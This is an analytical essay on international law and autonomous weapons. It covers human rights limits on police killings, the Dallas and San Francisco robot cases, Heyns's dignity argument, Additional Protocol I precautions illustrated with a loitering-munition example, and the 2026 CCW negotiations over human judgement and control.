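Human rights law judges a police shooting by the threat at the moment of the shot. If a commander approves shooting a hostage-taker at 9.00, on good evidence that he is about to kill, and the hostage-taker puts his gun on the floor at 9.04, the approval no longer justifies shooting him. By contrast, an army can approve attacks on a class of targets for a whole afternoon, because enemy soldiers, unlike criminal suspects, normally remain targets throughout. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016, writes that human rights law shows its respect for life most clearly by leaving the decision to kill until the last possible moment.

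A police commander can authorise a marksman in advance to fire if a hostage-taker raises his gun to the hostage's head. The marksman must still judge whether this is happening or whether the man is lifting the gun to hand it over. With an autonomous weapon, the software would make that judgement, and the commander would have to set conditions that covered everything else that might matter.

None of the three texts expressly requires a human to decide. In principle a machine could satisfy their tests if it assessed threats accurately enough, so the law only comes close to requiring a person. But the tests include warning, negotiation and arrest, so a machine that can only shoot or hold its fire will usually fail the test of last resort. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to judge necessity and proportionality because they cannot interpret complex contexts.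 In a longer report, it adds that they could not talk to a person well enough to defuse a situation, and that machines may never match people at some of these tasks. That last prediction is risky, because the AI models of late 2026 converse fluently and can describe what people in a video are doing, though doing so reliably in the second before a shot is much harder.

The rule on honest mistakes also assumes that a person decided to use force. If an autonomous weapon shot a man because it classified his phone as a gun, the weapon would have had no honest belief about him, so a court would have to examine what the people who deployed it had believed about situations in general, hours or months earlier. It is doubtful that such general beliefs could excuse the death of a particular man.

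Robots do have one real advantage, which is that they can wait longer before firing. Heyns points out that a frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Police officers often justify shootings by the danger to themselves. A robot has no life to defend, so police could use it to kill only in defence of somebody else, and in many encounters it could hold its fire. This is a good argument for sending robots into danger, but it doesn't show that they should decide when to shoot.

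### Remote control: Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and retreated into a college building. When negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

Officers steered the Dallas robot, the police chief approved the plan and a person triggered the explosion. A human was therefore in the loop at every step, but that does not settle whether the killing was necessary. The gunman had told negotiators that he had planted bombs and wanted to kill more officers, and storming his position would have exposed officers to his fire. But he was cornered, and the police could perhaps have waited. Using an explosive also ruled out wounding or capturing him. A grand jury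 declined to charge the officers in 2018, but it was applying American criminal law, not the human rights tests.

Two years before Dallas, in a report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns had questioned whether remote-controlled weapons should be considered lawful for police as readily as for armies. Police have a much stronger duty to consider the circumstances of each case, including what the person intends, and unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he told delegates that such systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as using minimum force and helping people in need. His predecessor, Philip Alston, wrote in a 2010 report, reprinted in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that outside armed conflict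 the use of drones for targeted killing "is almost never likely to ...". These objections apply no matter how carefully the operator decides, because operating from a distance removes the alternatives to killing.

San Francisco tried to write rules for such cases. California requires local elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, and on 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed police to kill with remote-controlled robots. The policy required an imminent risk to life that outweighed any other force option. Only a few of the most senior officers could authorise lethal use, and only after officers had tried other force or de-escalation, or had concluded that neither would work. A week later, after protests, the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

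A person would have controlled each machine, although the public argument was about "killer robots". The approval rule was a genuine ex ante review by someone with the power to refuse, but its timing was a weakness. A chief at headquarters knows only what officers at the scene report, and the suspect may drop his gun before the robot reaches him. The operator would have had to reassess the threat through the robot's camera just before triggering the charge, and the chief's approval could have discouraged the operator from changing course.

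Autonomy in policing may look less dramatic than either case. Heyns's 2014 report describes a system developed in Germany that automatically releases tear gas if intruders ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. Once someone has switched it on, nobody considers whether the intruder is a burglar, a lost child or a person who did not understand the warning.

### What human rights bodies have concluded about autonomous weapons

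Police use of tear gas and Tasers must also be necessary and proportionate. Under General Comment 36, police may use less lethal weapons only where milder measures have failed or clearly would fail. Amnesty International (2021) concludes that robotic weapons, whether lethal or less lethal, cannot make lawful decisions about force if they lack meaningful and effective human control.

In paragraph 65 of the same General Comment, the Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It considers that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state without banning the weapons. A police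 force that could not show how its system recognises surrender would not meet that burden.

The Committee went further in General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, saying that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force to people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. General comments carry weight as interpretations of the Covenant, but they do not bind states the way the treaty does.

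In 2014 Heyns asked whether police could ever lawfully use autonomous weapons. He later answered that those without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement, where officers have a duty to protect the public and the law demands a more personal judgement from them than from soldiers. In 2016 he also warned that, because UN disarmament bodies discuss weapons of war, there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not take up the use of autonomous weapons in policing.

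Military and police uses of autonomous weapons are hard to treat separately, because weapons move from armies to police forces. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons built to target people in war might end up in law enforcement. Citing guidance on autonomous weapons from the UN human rights office, it said such use "would likely be incompatible" with the human rights rules on absolute necessity, last resort, proportionality, precaution and accountability. This is one of its reasons for proposing a ban.

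### The dignity argument and its critics

If software came to judge threats more accurately than officers do, the case for a human decision would depend much more on dignity. Heyns's fullest version of the dignity argument is about war, but most of it applies at least as well to the police.

Heyns holds that nobody should die by force unless another person has considered whether it is necessary in that case. People who write targeting software, or switch on an autonomous weapon, decide to kill in advance, for hypothetical situations. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which a legislature imposes on everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights bodies object to such penalties because a judge must be able to consider the individual's case. An autonomous weapon likewise treats its target as an instance of a type, an object to destroy. The target also loses any chance, however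 faint, of appealing to the humanity of the person on the other side.

Heyns requires a person to deliberate somewhere in the process that leads to the attack, but not separately before every shot. He accepts autonomous functions under meaningful human control. In policing, the other legal tests are stricter than his dignity argument on this point, because they apply each time an officer fires.

The argument's legal basis also varies by treaty. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects dignity, the European Convention does not list it as a right, and the Covenant mentions it only in passing.

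One reply to the dignity argument is that humans often kill carelessly. An officer who shoots in panic, or out of contempt for the victim, has not considered that person's worth, and it is hard to see how this respects the victim's dignity more than a machine would. Heyns concedes that some people lack any sense of the importance of life, but says that machines by their nature can never have it. However, what humans are capable of does not help the victim of a careless officer. The reply doesn't defeat the dignity argument, but it makes the argument more demanding, because a human who confirms the software's choice without thinking doesn't satisfy it either.

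Critics also say that outcomes matter more to the victim than the identity of the decision-maker. If officers would wrongly kill ten people in a year and a machine four, insisting on officers means six more wrongful deaths. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports a similar claim by supporters of autonomous weapons in war, who expect less harm to civilians, but objects that the weapons could still be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos of the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, says the dignity objection would stand even if the machines made no errors. A defender of human decisions must then either accept some additional wrongful deaths or explain why the machine's better record would not last. Heyns accepts the first option and argues that restrictions on force are "not simply a numbers game". This position is coherent, but much easier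 to hold when the difference in deaths is small.

Heyns's point about mercy is weaker for the police than for soldiers. In war, the law permits many killings that a decent person might refuse to carry out. He gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. When a police officer may lawfully kill a suspect, someone else's life already depends on the shot, so mercy towards the suspect could mean that a hostage dies.

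## What the law of armed conflict requires a person to decide

A military commander can settle far more in advance than a police officer can, but still has to make several judgements before an attack. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), a 1977 treaty on wars between states, requires most of them. The treaty doesn't mention autonomous weapons or human review, so lawyers and governments disagree about whether an army can follow its rules if no person checks each target.

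### The judgements in Articles 41, 51 and 57

Article 57 deals with precautions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it to a minimum, as far as this is feasible;
- refrain from the attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

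Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, says these duties are clear standards of conduct, worded flexibly because mistakes are inevitable. A commander who never checks a target breaks Article 57 even if the building turns out to be a barracks, but a careful commander who hits the wrong building has not necessarily broken it.

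Verification depends on both the facts about a target and the timing of the attack. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank normally qualifies by its nature. A hotel qualifies only while it houses troops, and a bridge may qualify because enemy forces are about to cross it. If in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

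Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is difficult because the two have no common unit of measurement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, states that commanders must also count foreseeable indirect harm. For example, if bombing a power station cuts off electricity to a hospital miles away, the foreseeable deaths in the hospital count.

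Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon that targets troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could well trigger it. It considers the attack equally indiscriminate if the user doesn't know what else could trigger the weapon. On this view, a commander who launches the weapon without knowing what could trigger it breaks the law, whatever it hits.

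Soldiers may no longer be attacked once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 41 protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

A soldier can gain this protection within seconds, and the signs are ambiguous. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Sensor data may also look much the same whether a man is laying down his rifle or about to raise it.

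### States outside the Protocol

The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, though Russia and China are. Customary law still binds those six states, even without a treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law found that distinction, proportionality, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the protection of people out of the fight are all customary rules. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, cites Rule 15 of the study as clearly establishing the duty to take precautions. The study also concluded that nearly all these rules apply in civil wars, which Additional Protocol I mostly does not cover.

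The United States has criticised the study's method, but it accepts the main rules. Its delegate said that any use of a lethal autonomous weapon is an attack, and that distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply to it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript of the morning meeting on 1 September). The gaps in membership therefore matter less for the main rules than for details such as the presumption in cases of doubt. Until it reversed its position in 2023, the Pentagon denied in its *Law of War Manual* that custom contained any presumption of civilian status.

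### One attack, several strikes

The duties in Articles 51 and 57 apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify whether an attack is one shot, one salvo or a whole operation. This matters for human review because a person has to make the required judgements for each attack, not each shot.

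When a battery fires forty shells at a barracks, the commander weighs the civilian harm once for the whole bombardment and is not expected to decide separately on each shell. If the same approach applies to a weapon that searches for its own targets, a commander can authorise one attack in which the weapon carries out many engagements that no person reviews individually.

Suppose a commander launches four loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it and explode. These home in on the signals of a particular type of enemy air-defence radar, broadly as Israel's Harpy does. They search a 20-by-15-kilometre rectangle for two hours, and each can destroy one radar. The commander has authorised up to four strikes without choosing any particular radar.

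One can describe this as a single attack. Several states, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that attackers should assess military advantage for the attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. Article 51 also supports this view. It forbids attackers from treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as one objective when they bombard it, and there would be little need for this rule if an attack could never cover more than one objective.

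The ICRC acknowledges that views differ but counts four attacks, because it considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object to be an attack. It holds that each attack begins when a human activates the weapon. It argues that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, since the weapon then proceeds without them. It also compares autonomous weapons with landmines. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

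The first of these arguments is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a human must make the assessment and then sets the start of the attack at a time when a human can. But the result is sensible, because otherwise a commander could claim that the attack had not yet begun at launch, so there was nothing to assess.

Neither way of counting requires anybody to approve each radar separately. Even if there are four attacks, they all begin with the same launch, and the commander can assess them together. But the count affects how the commander weighs the harm. Suppose three radars stand on empty hills and the fourth beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill twelve civilians. If the raid is one attack, the commander weighs the twelve deaths against the value of destroying all four radars, but if each strike is an attack, the commander weighs them against the value of destroying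 the fourth radar alone.

Here the ICRC takes a middle position. If the radars belong to a single air-defence system that the army is trying to disable, the commander may value each strike in light of that aim. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must justify each one by its own military advantage. The ICRC also insists that an attack "as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits, so a month of hunting for radars across a province could hardly qualify.

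### Before the launch

The commander cannot know which radars the munitions will find, and so has to think about everything they might hit. This requires knowledge of at least the following:

- what signal sets off the munition, and whether anything else in the rectangle transmits a similar one, such as a weather radar or an airport;
- how well the munition works at that time of day and in that weather, and how it reacts to jamming and decoys;
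- where the enemy is likely to put its radars, and who will be living, working or travelling near those places during the two hours;
- what the munition does if the radar switches off in mid-dive, or if it finds nothing before the time runs out;
- whether anyone can watch the munition and call it off, and up to what point.

With this information the commander must decide whether everything that fits the profile in that area is likely to be a military objective and to remain one. Military radars are a fairly easy case because they are military by nature and seldom change status. The commander must also decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, whether another available weapon would endanger fewer people, and whether to shrink the area or shorten the time.

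The weighing is harder when a person doesn't pick the target. Suppose a village covers 6 of the rectangle's 300 square kilometres, and a strike there would kill ten people. If the radars were spread evenly, each strike would have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the village, and the four strikes would cause an average of 0.8 deaths. A commander might well accept that risk to destroy four radars.

The ICRC would not let the commander rely on the average. It wants users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active. If killing ten villagers would be excessive for one radar, a low probability of that outcome does not make the strike acceptable. The average may also be unreliable, because radar crews may park among houses in the hope of protection.

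The ICRC limits its standard to changes that are reasonably foreseeable, though no weapon could meet the standard if it were taken literally. Article 57 refers only to harm that "may be expected". Similarly, Singapore's delegate said on the afternoon of 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that the legal standard is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction. The disagreement makes little practical difference in this example. If the commander can foresee a strike on the village and can exclude the village by entering its coordinates, doing so is a feasible precaution under Article 57 anyway.

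### After the launch

Circumstances may change while the munitions are circling. Some changes make a strike unlawful, and others have no legal effect.

| What changes | What it means for the attack | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| A column of refugees stops beside a radar | The radar is still a military objective, but the civilian harm may now be excessive | Suspend that strike until the column moves on, or cancel it |
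| An airport radar that the planners had overlooked starts transmitting a similar signal | The munition may dive into a civilian object | Exclude the airport, or cancel the mission |
| The attacker's own troops capture a radar | Destroying it no longer offers a military advantage | Cancel the strike |
| The enemy switches off a radar | The radar remains a military objective | Nothing, unless the munition reacts in a way that endangers civilians |

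The duty to cancel or suspend arises when the problem "becomes apparent", but Article 57 does not specify to whom. The outline in the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* treats cancellation as a general duty, separate from the additional duties of those who plan or decide on the attack. A junior operator who sees the refugees on a screen therefore has a duty to act and can't leave the matter to the commander who approved the plan.

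When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel an attack. This is reasonable, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but it could let an army avoid the duty by using munitions with no camera or radio link. After launch, nobody would see a reason to cancel the attack or be able to stop the munitions.

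In the afternoon session recorded by the United Nations, Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. He raised the problem that if the law requires only care, a diligent commander has done enough even if the system lets people do little or nothing afterwards. Norway's delegate concluded that if the law requires a judgement at some point, the person making it must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

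The ICRC addresses the problem through the choice of weapon. In its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the army also has munitions that an operator can call off, Article 57 may require the commander to use those. Article 57 will not always require this, because the enemy may be jamming radio signals or the link may reveal the operator's location. The United States takes a similar view of feasibility. It accepts measures to monitor and intervene "to the extent feasible", but says they are sometimes not feasible at all.

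Circumstances can change too late for a person to stop an attack. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort. For an ordinary artillery shell, this is the moment of firing. An autonomous munition could still break off its dive if its software detected a bus beside the radar it was attacking. Such a feature might save lives, but according to the ICRC it does not by itself fulfil the user's duty to take all feasible precautions. Orders given before the attack are not enough either, because the duty to cancel continues after they are issued.

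### Whether a human must approve each target

The United States is firmest in denying that existing law separately requires human control. At the morning session on 1 September, recorded by the United Nations, its delegate said that the concepts of control and judgement have no status in customary law. He did not think that existing law requires "a specific determination of legal compliance", or that one is always possible in practice. Turkey agreed that no customary rule requires human control. In the afternoon, Israel argued that the rules require a lawful outcome rather than a particular way of making decisions.

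There are good arguments that the law does not require a person to approve each target. Neither the Protocol nor the customary rules mention such approval. For decades navies have used close-in guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and states have generally treated these weapons as lawful. Singapore noted that in air defence a person may have only seconds to react, which is too little time to intervene meaningfully. If the law required a person to approve every target, many of these systems would be illegal, and hardly any state believes that they are.

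But in the afternoon session the United States delegate listed three things that the rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian deaths, and measures to limit civilian harm. This seems little different from a determination of legality. A commander who estimates the deaths and the military gain and then launches the munitions has in effect decided that the deaths are not excessive.

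Israel's argument goes further but is weaker. Article 57 requires people to verify targets, take precautions and refrain from certain attacks. These duties govern how attackers behave, so an attacker who neglects them breaks the law even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt.

The ICRC told the expert group that humans must "control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", though humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It regards this requirement as a consequence of existing rules. If Article 51 forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, the attacker must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. France largely agrees, adding that commanders can exercise control in many forms and that people can build in some of it during development.

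On this reading, the commander controls the effects by choosing the signal, the rectangle and the two hours, so nobody has to approve the attack on each radar. A close-in gun on a warship can pass the same test because it fires at fast incoming objects in a small area, usually under supervision. A munition that searches a whole country for anything resembling a truck would almost certainly fail, even if someone had formally approved the launch.

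The reading is vaguer about cases in between. The Protocol sets no maximum area or duration, and neither Article 51 nor Article 57 uses the word "control". The ICRC wants new treaty rules partly for this reason. It concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and it says in its August 2026 working paper that some of its proposed rules would strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law).

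Other states want a person to make the judgement closer to the strike. Sri Lanka's delegate told the group that assessing proportionality, distinguishing fighters from civilians and recognising surrender require "cognitive subjective reasoning that machines simply cannot perform". She called indirect control a legal loophole. Mali also wanted humans to choose and engage targets individually during an attack, if the automatic transcript of its statement is accurate.

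Ireland and Norway are more moderate, and neither asks for constant direct control. In the morning session, Ireland argued that a single decision made before activation becomes less meaningful as the weapon continues to operate. Norway accepted that a decision before launch is sometimes enough, but not always, because attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess when circumstances change.

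These states' best argument concerns the protection of people who surrender. A commander can judge two hours before a strike that a military radar will still be a military radar when the strike takes place, but nobody can judge that far ahead whether a particular soldier will have surrendered. Article 41 protects people who should be recognised "in the circumstances" as out of the fight, which seems to require a person or a machine able to recognise them at the time of the strike.

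An autonomous weapon that targets people would make a surrendering soldier himself its target, which Article 41 prohibits. Gunners shelling a trench from 20 kilometres away can't see who is surrendering either, but they aim at the position, and nobody considers all such shelling illegal. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that a swarm that could not recognise surrender might leave no survivors and so violate the ban on denying quarter.

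This argument is strong against weapons that target people but weak against those that target radars. It also depends partly on technology, because the ICRC has in mind weapons that compare sensor readings with a generalised profile. A system that could interpret a whole scene might recognise many surrenders that those weapons would miss.

The ICRC's reading fits the existing rules best because it upholds the duties in Articles 51 and 57 without making old and widely accepted weapons illegal. The orders for the radar raid would be nearly the same under this reading as under the American position. The two would differ more over a munition that nobody can recall, especially if the army also had one that an operator could stop.

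### What follows from the fact that the law binds people

Many supporters of human control make a simpler argument: since the law binds people and not machines, a human must make the decision.

The ICRC makes a version of this argument. It notes that the law explicitly assigns some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it says that humans must determine whether their attacks are lawful and remain accountable for those determinations. The ICRC holds that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, though people sometimes describe the weapon as making a decision.

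At a minimum, then, a person must decide to carry out the attack, with enough information to make the judgements in Article 57. A commander who approves the radar raid without knowing that there is a village in the rectangle has not done what the article requires.

It probably also follows that the commander may not leave the legal judgement to software. Czechia's delegate, who was otherwise close to the American position, took this view in the morning session recorded by the United Nations. People may exercise their judgement long before a strike, for instance when they test the system or define its targets. Technical systems may classify objects, but they should not be understood as performing the legal assessment. A commander may rely on software's estimate that a strike will kill three civilians if there is good reason to trust it, much as commanders rely on intelligence officers, but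 must still decide whether three deaths are too many.

The duties in the law of armed conflict bind people, but this alone does not mean that a human must approve each target. Tax law requires people to file correct returns, and they remain liable even if software fills in every line. A person bound by a duty is responsible if something goes wrong, but a further argument, such as the one about surrendering soldiers, is needed to show which steps that person must carry out by hand.

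An opposing argument is that the law should not require a person to do the analysis that Article 57 prescribes if a machine could do it better, because the purpose of the analysis is to protect civilians.

This argument is persuasive for verification. If software could distinguish an air-defence radar from a weather radar more accurately than an analyst, the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target might require commanders to use it. The argument is less persuasive for proportionality, because no measurement can establish that twelve deaths are excessive for one radar. Ukraine's delegate reminded the group in the afternoon session that international criminal courts apply the standard of a reasonable military commander. Software could learn to imitate the answers commanders have given, but a court would still have to decide whether the person who launched the attack acted reasonably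 in accepting the software's answer.

Sri Lanka offered another reason for a human decision. Criminal liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, and it may be hard to convict a commander for a strike that nobody specifically decided on. This gap in criminal law is a good reason to want clearer rules, but it does not show that the law on attacks already requires a human to approve each target. States could close the gap in other ways, for instance by making it a crime to launch a weapon recklessly.

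## What states have agreed about human control of weapons

Existing law may not settle how far people must control autonomous weapons, and states have been discussing a new rule for more than a decade. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text about human control, with fewer concrete duties than earlier drafts. In November they gave themselves two more years to decide what to do with it.

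### The expert group and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the CCW because states can add protocols to that treaty, usually one for each type of weapon. In 1995, for example, they added a ban on blinding lasers before any army had used them. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the subject to 2013, when the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts. They later set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all 128 parties. Its 2023 mandate required the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The elements are meant for a later text, which could be a treaty or only guidance.

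The group decides by consensus, without a vote, so a text passes only if no state objects. This favours states that want weaker text. If one delegation rejects a sentence, the chair has to soften it or drop it. A delegation that wants a stronger sentence can only threaten to block the whole report, and if it did so, it would lose the parts it likes.

India, Japan and South Korea defend the arrangement because it keeps the major military powers in the talks. A rule on human control would indeed achieve much more if the United States, Russia and China had all accepted it. But those three powers might accept a rule because it requires nothing they don't already do.

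### From the December draft to the adopted report

In the December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. The draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure this judgement and control. Further drafts followed on 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's document list. The group adopted its final report on 4 September.

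The table compares the first and last of these texts. The right-hand column is based on the accounts of the chair and several delegates and the summary in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
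| Limits on the operation | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Types of target, duration, area and scale |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, even by learning during use | Apparently no agreed limit |
| Stopping the weapon | People can deactivate it in time, or it disables itself | People can stop or disable it where feasible |
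| Foreseeing the effects | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects | People can understand the use and the anticipated effects |
| What it may attack | Military objects only | No such limit |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Apparently nothing |

The July draft was stricter than the December one in some respects. The ICRC welcomed the July draft's requirements that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, along with four specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. It warned states not to lose "the current level of detail". During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked states to keep two of the measures, one reserving any change of targets or mission for humans and the other ensuring that the weapon could be switched off.

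Much of that detail came out of the text on the last day. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had forced out safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to a summary by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. In that account, the diplomats also removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. They did so with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

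Austria's delegate gave a similar account the following week without naming any country. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the delegate complains of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" made at the last minute. The American delegate said the group had simply needed more time on some issues, such as when and how states should review modified weapons. Both accounts could be true, but Austria's makes the Post's story more credible.

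It is less clear how much the deleted review clause required. If the Post was describing a later version of the human "assessment of legal obligations" in the December draft, states gave up a vague duty that probably did not require a person to check every target.

The limit on a weapon changing its own mission seems to have been dropped from the report in the final hours. That afternoon Turkey's delegate was still explaining how her government understood a paragraph on mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, France's delegate said limits on such changes were among the elements missing from the report. This would be a serious loss, because a commander who approves attacks on radars for two hours has reviewed very little if the system can extend the time or widen the target category by itself.

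The adopted definition also narrows the text because, according to 日本時事新聞, it excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. An officer using a decision-support system makes those choices, at least formally. The report calls on states to take measures against automation bias in autonomous weapons, but it apparently sets no standard for an officer who approves whatever targets ordinary software proposes.

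### The dispute over word order

The main phrase began as "human judgement and control". By the time of adoption, the Turkish and American delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the first version but only judgement in the second, so the control could come from something other than a person, such as a boundary that engineers have programmed into the weapon.

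Israel and the United Kingdom preferred the second version. Human Rights Watch "strongly" recommended linking the word "human" to both nouns.

Air defence shows why governments cared about the wording. Singapore objected that constant control is impossible there. If the rule requires human control, a critic could argue that a warship's automatic gun breaks it. If the rule requires control and human judgement, the captain exercises judgement by switching the gun on, and the gun's settings, such as the speed and direction of the objects it may fire at, provide the control.

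Turkey responded to the same worry by recording its own interpretation shortly before adoption. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Italy's delegate understood the agreed concepts to cover judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Russia called human control important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

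Panama and Bangladesh wanted firmer duties. After the adoption, Panama's delegate regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

The fear that the original word order would have outlawed air defence seems exaggerated. The December phrase began with "context-appropriate", which allows for a gun that has two seconds to react, and existing practice would have supported that reading. The word order could still matter later, because lawyers would interpret a future protocol by the ordinary meaning of its words, and a government could cite Turkey's statement as evidence of what states had intended. For now, the deleted measures are the bigger loss, because an army can satisfy either phrase in many ways but can't easily argue that a weapon which rewrites its own mission complies with a rule against weapons doing that.

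The December draft used only "should" in its paragraphs on legal reviews of weapons and on human judgement and control. When Turkey later listed examples of paragraphs containing "must", it included the one on legal reviews but not the one on human judgement and control. Turkey's list was not exhaustive, but it suggests that states were readier to accept a firm duty to examine a weapon in advance than a firm duty to control its use.

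### The bans that states left out

The ICRC asked the group to write its two proposals into the July draft. The ban on targeting people would have covered autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. A munition that searches for tanks would still be legal, even though a tank has a crew, because its target profile describes the vehicle.

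The ICRC's other proposal is to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An army may attack the bus while the soldiers are on board, but an autonomous weapon that arrives after they have left would hit a bus full of civilians. This risk is much lower with a missile launcher, because it remains a military objective.

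The December draft already included something similar, a request that states use autonomous weapons only against "military objects", which would include the bus while it carried soldiers. Read literally, this would also have ruled out targeting people, since a person is not an object. States removed the restriction before July, and the ICRC could not get it restored.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch had criticised a related gap in the December draft, which directed states to ensure human judgement and control but did not prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. A weapon that nobody can control might be unlawful under the general rules, but a government could dispute that case by case.

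Both ICRC proposals were most likely left out because, as the ICRC accepts, they would have added to existing law. In March 2026 a Reuters report in ThePrint named Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose new binding instruments because they think existing law is enough. Turkey agreed to the September report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations. Under a consensus rule, any of these governments could block a new prohibition.

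Russia sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons for reducing harm in war, and the United States also argues that autonomy can lower the risk to civilians. This is plausible for a munition that turns away when a bus appears. It is a weaker argument against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because such a munition would remain legal as long as it targets radars or tanks.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

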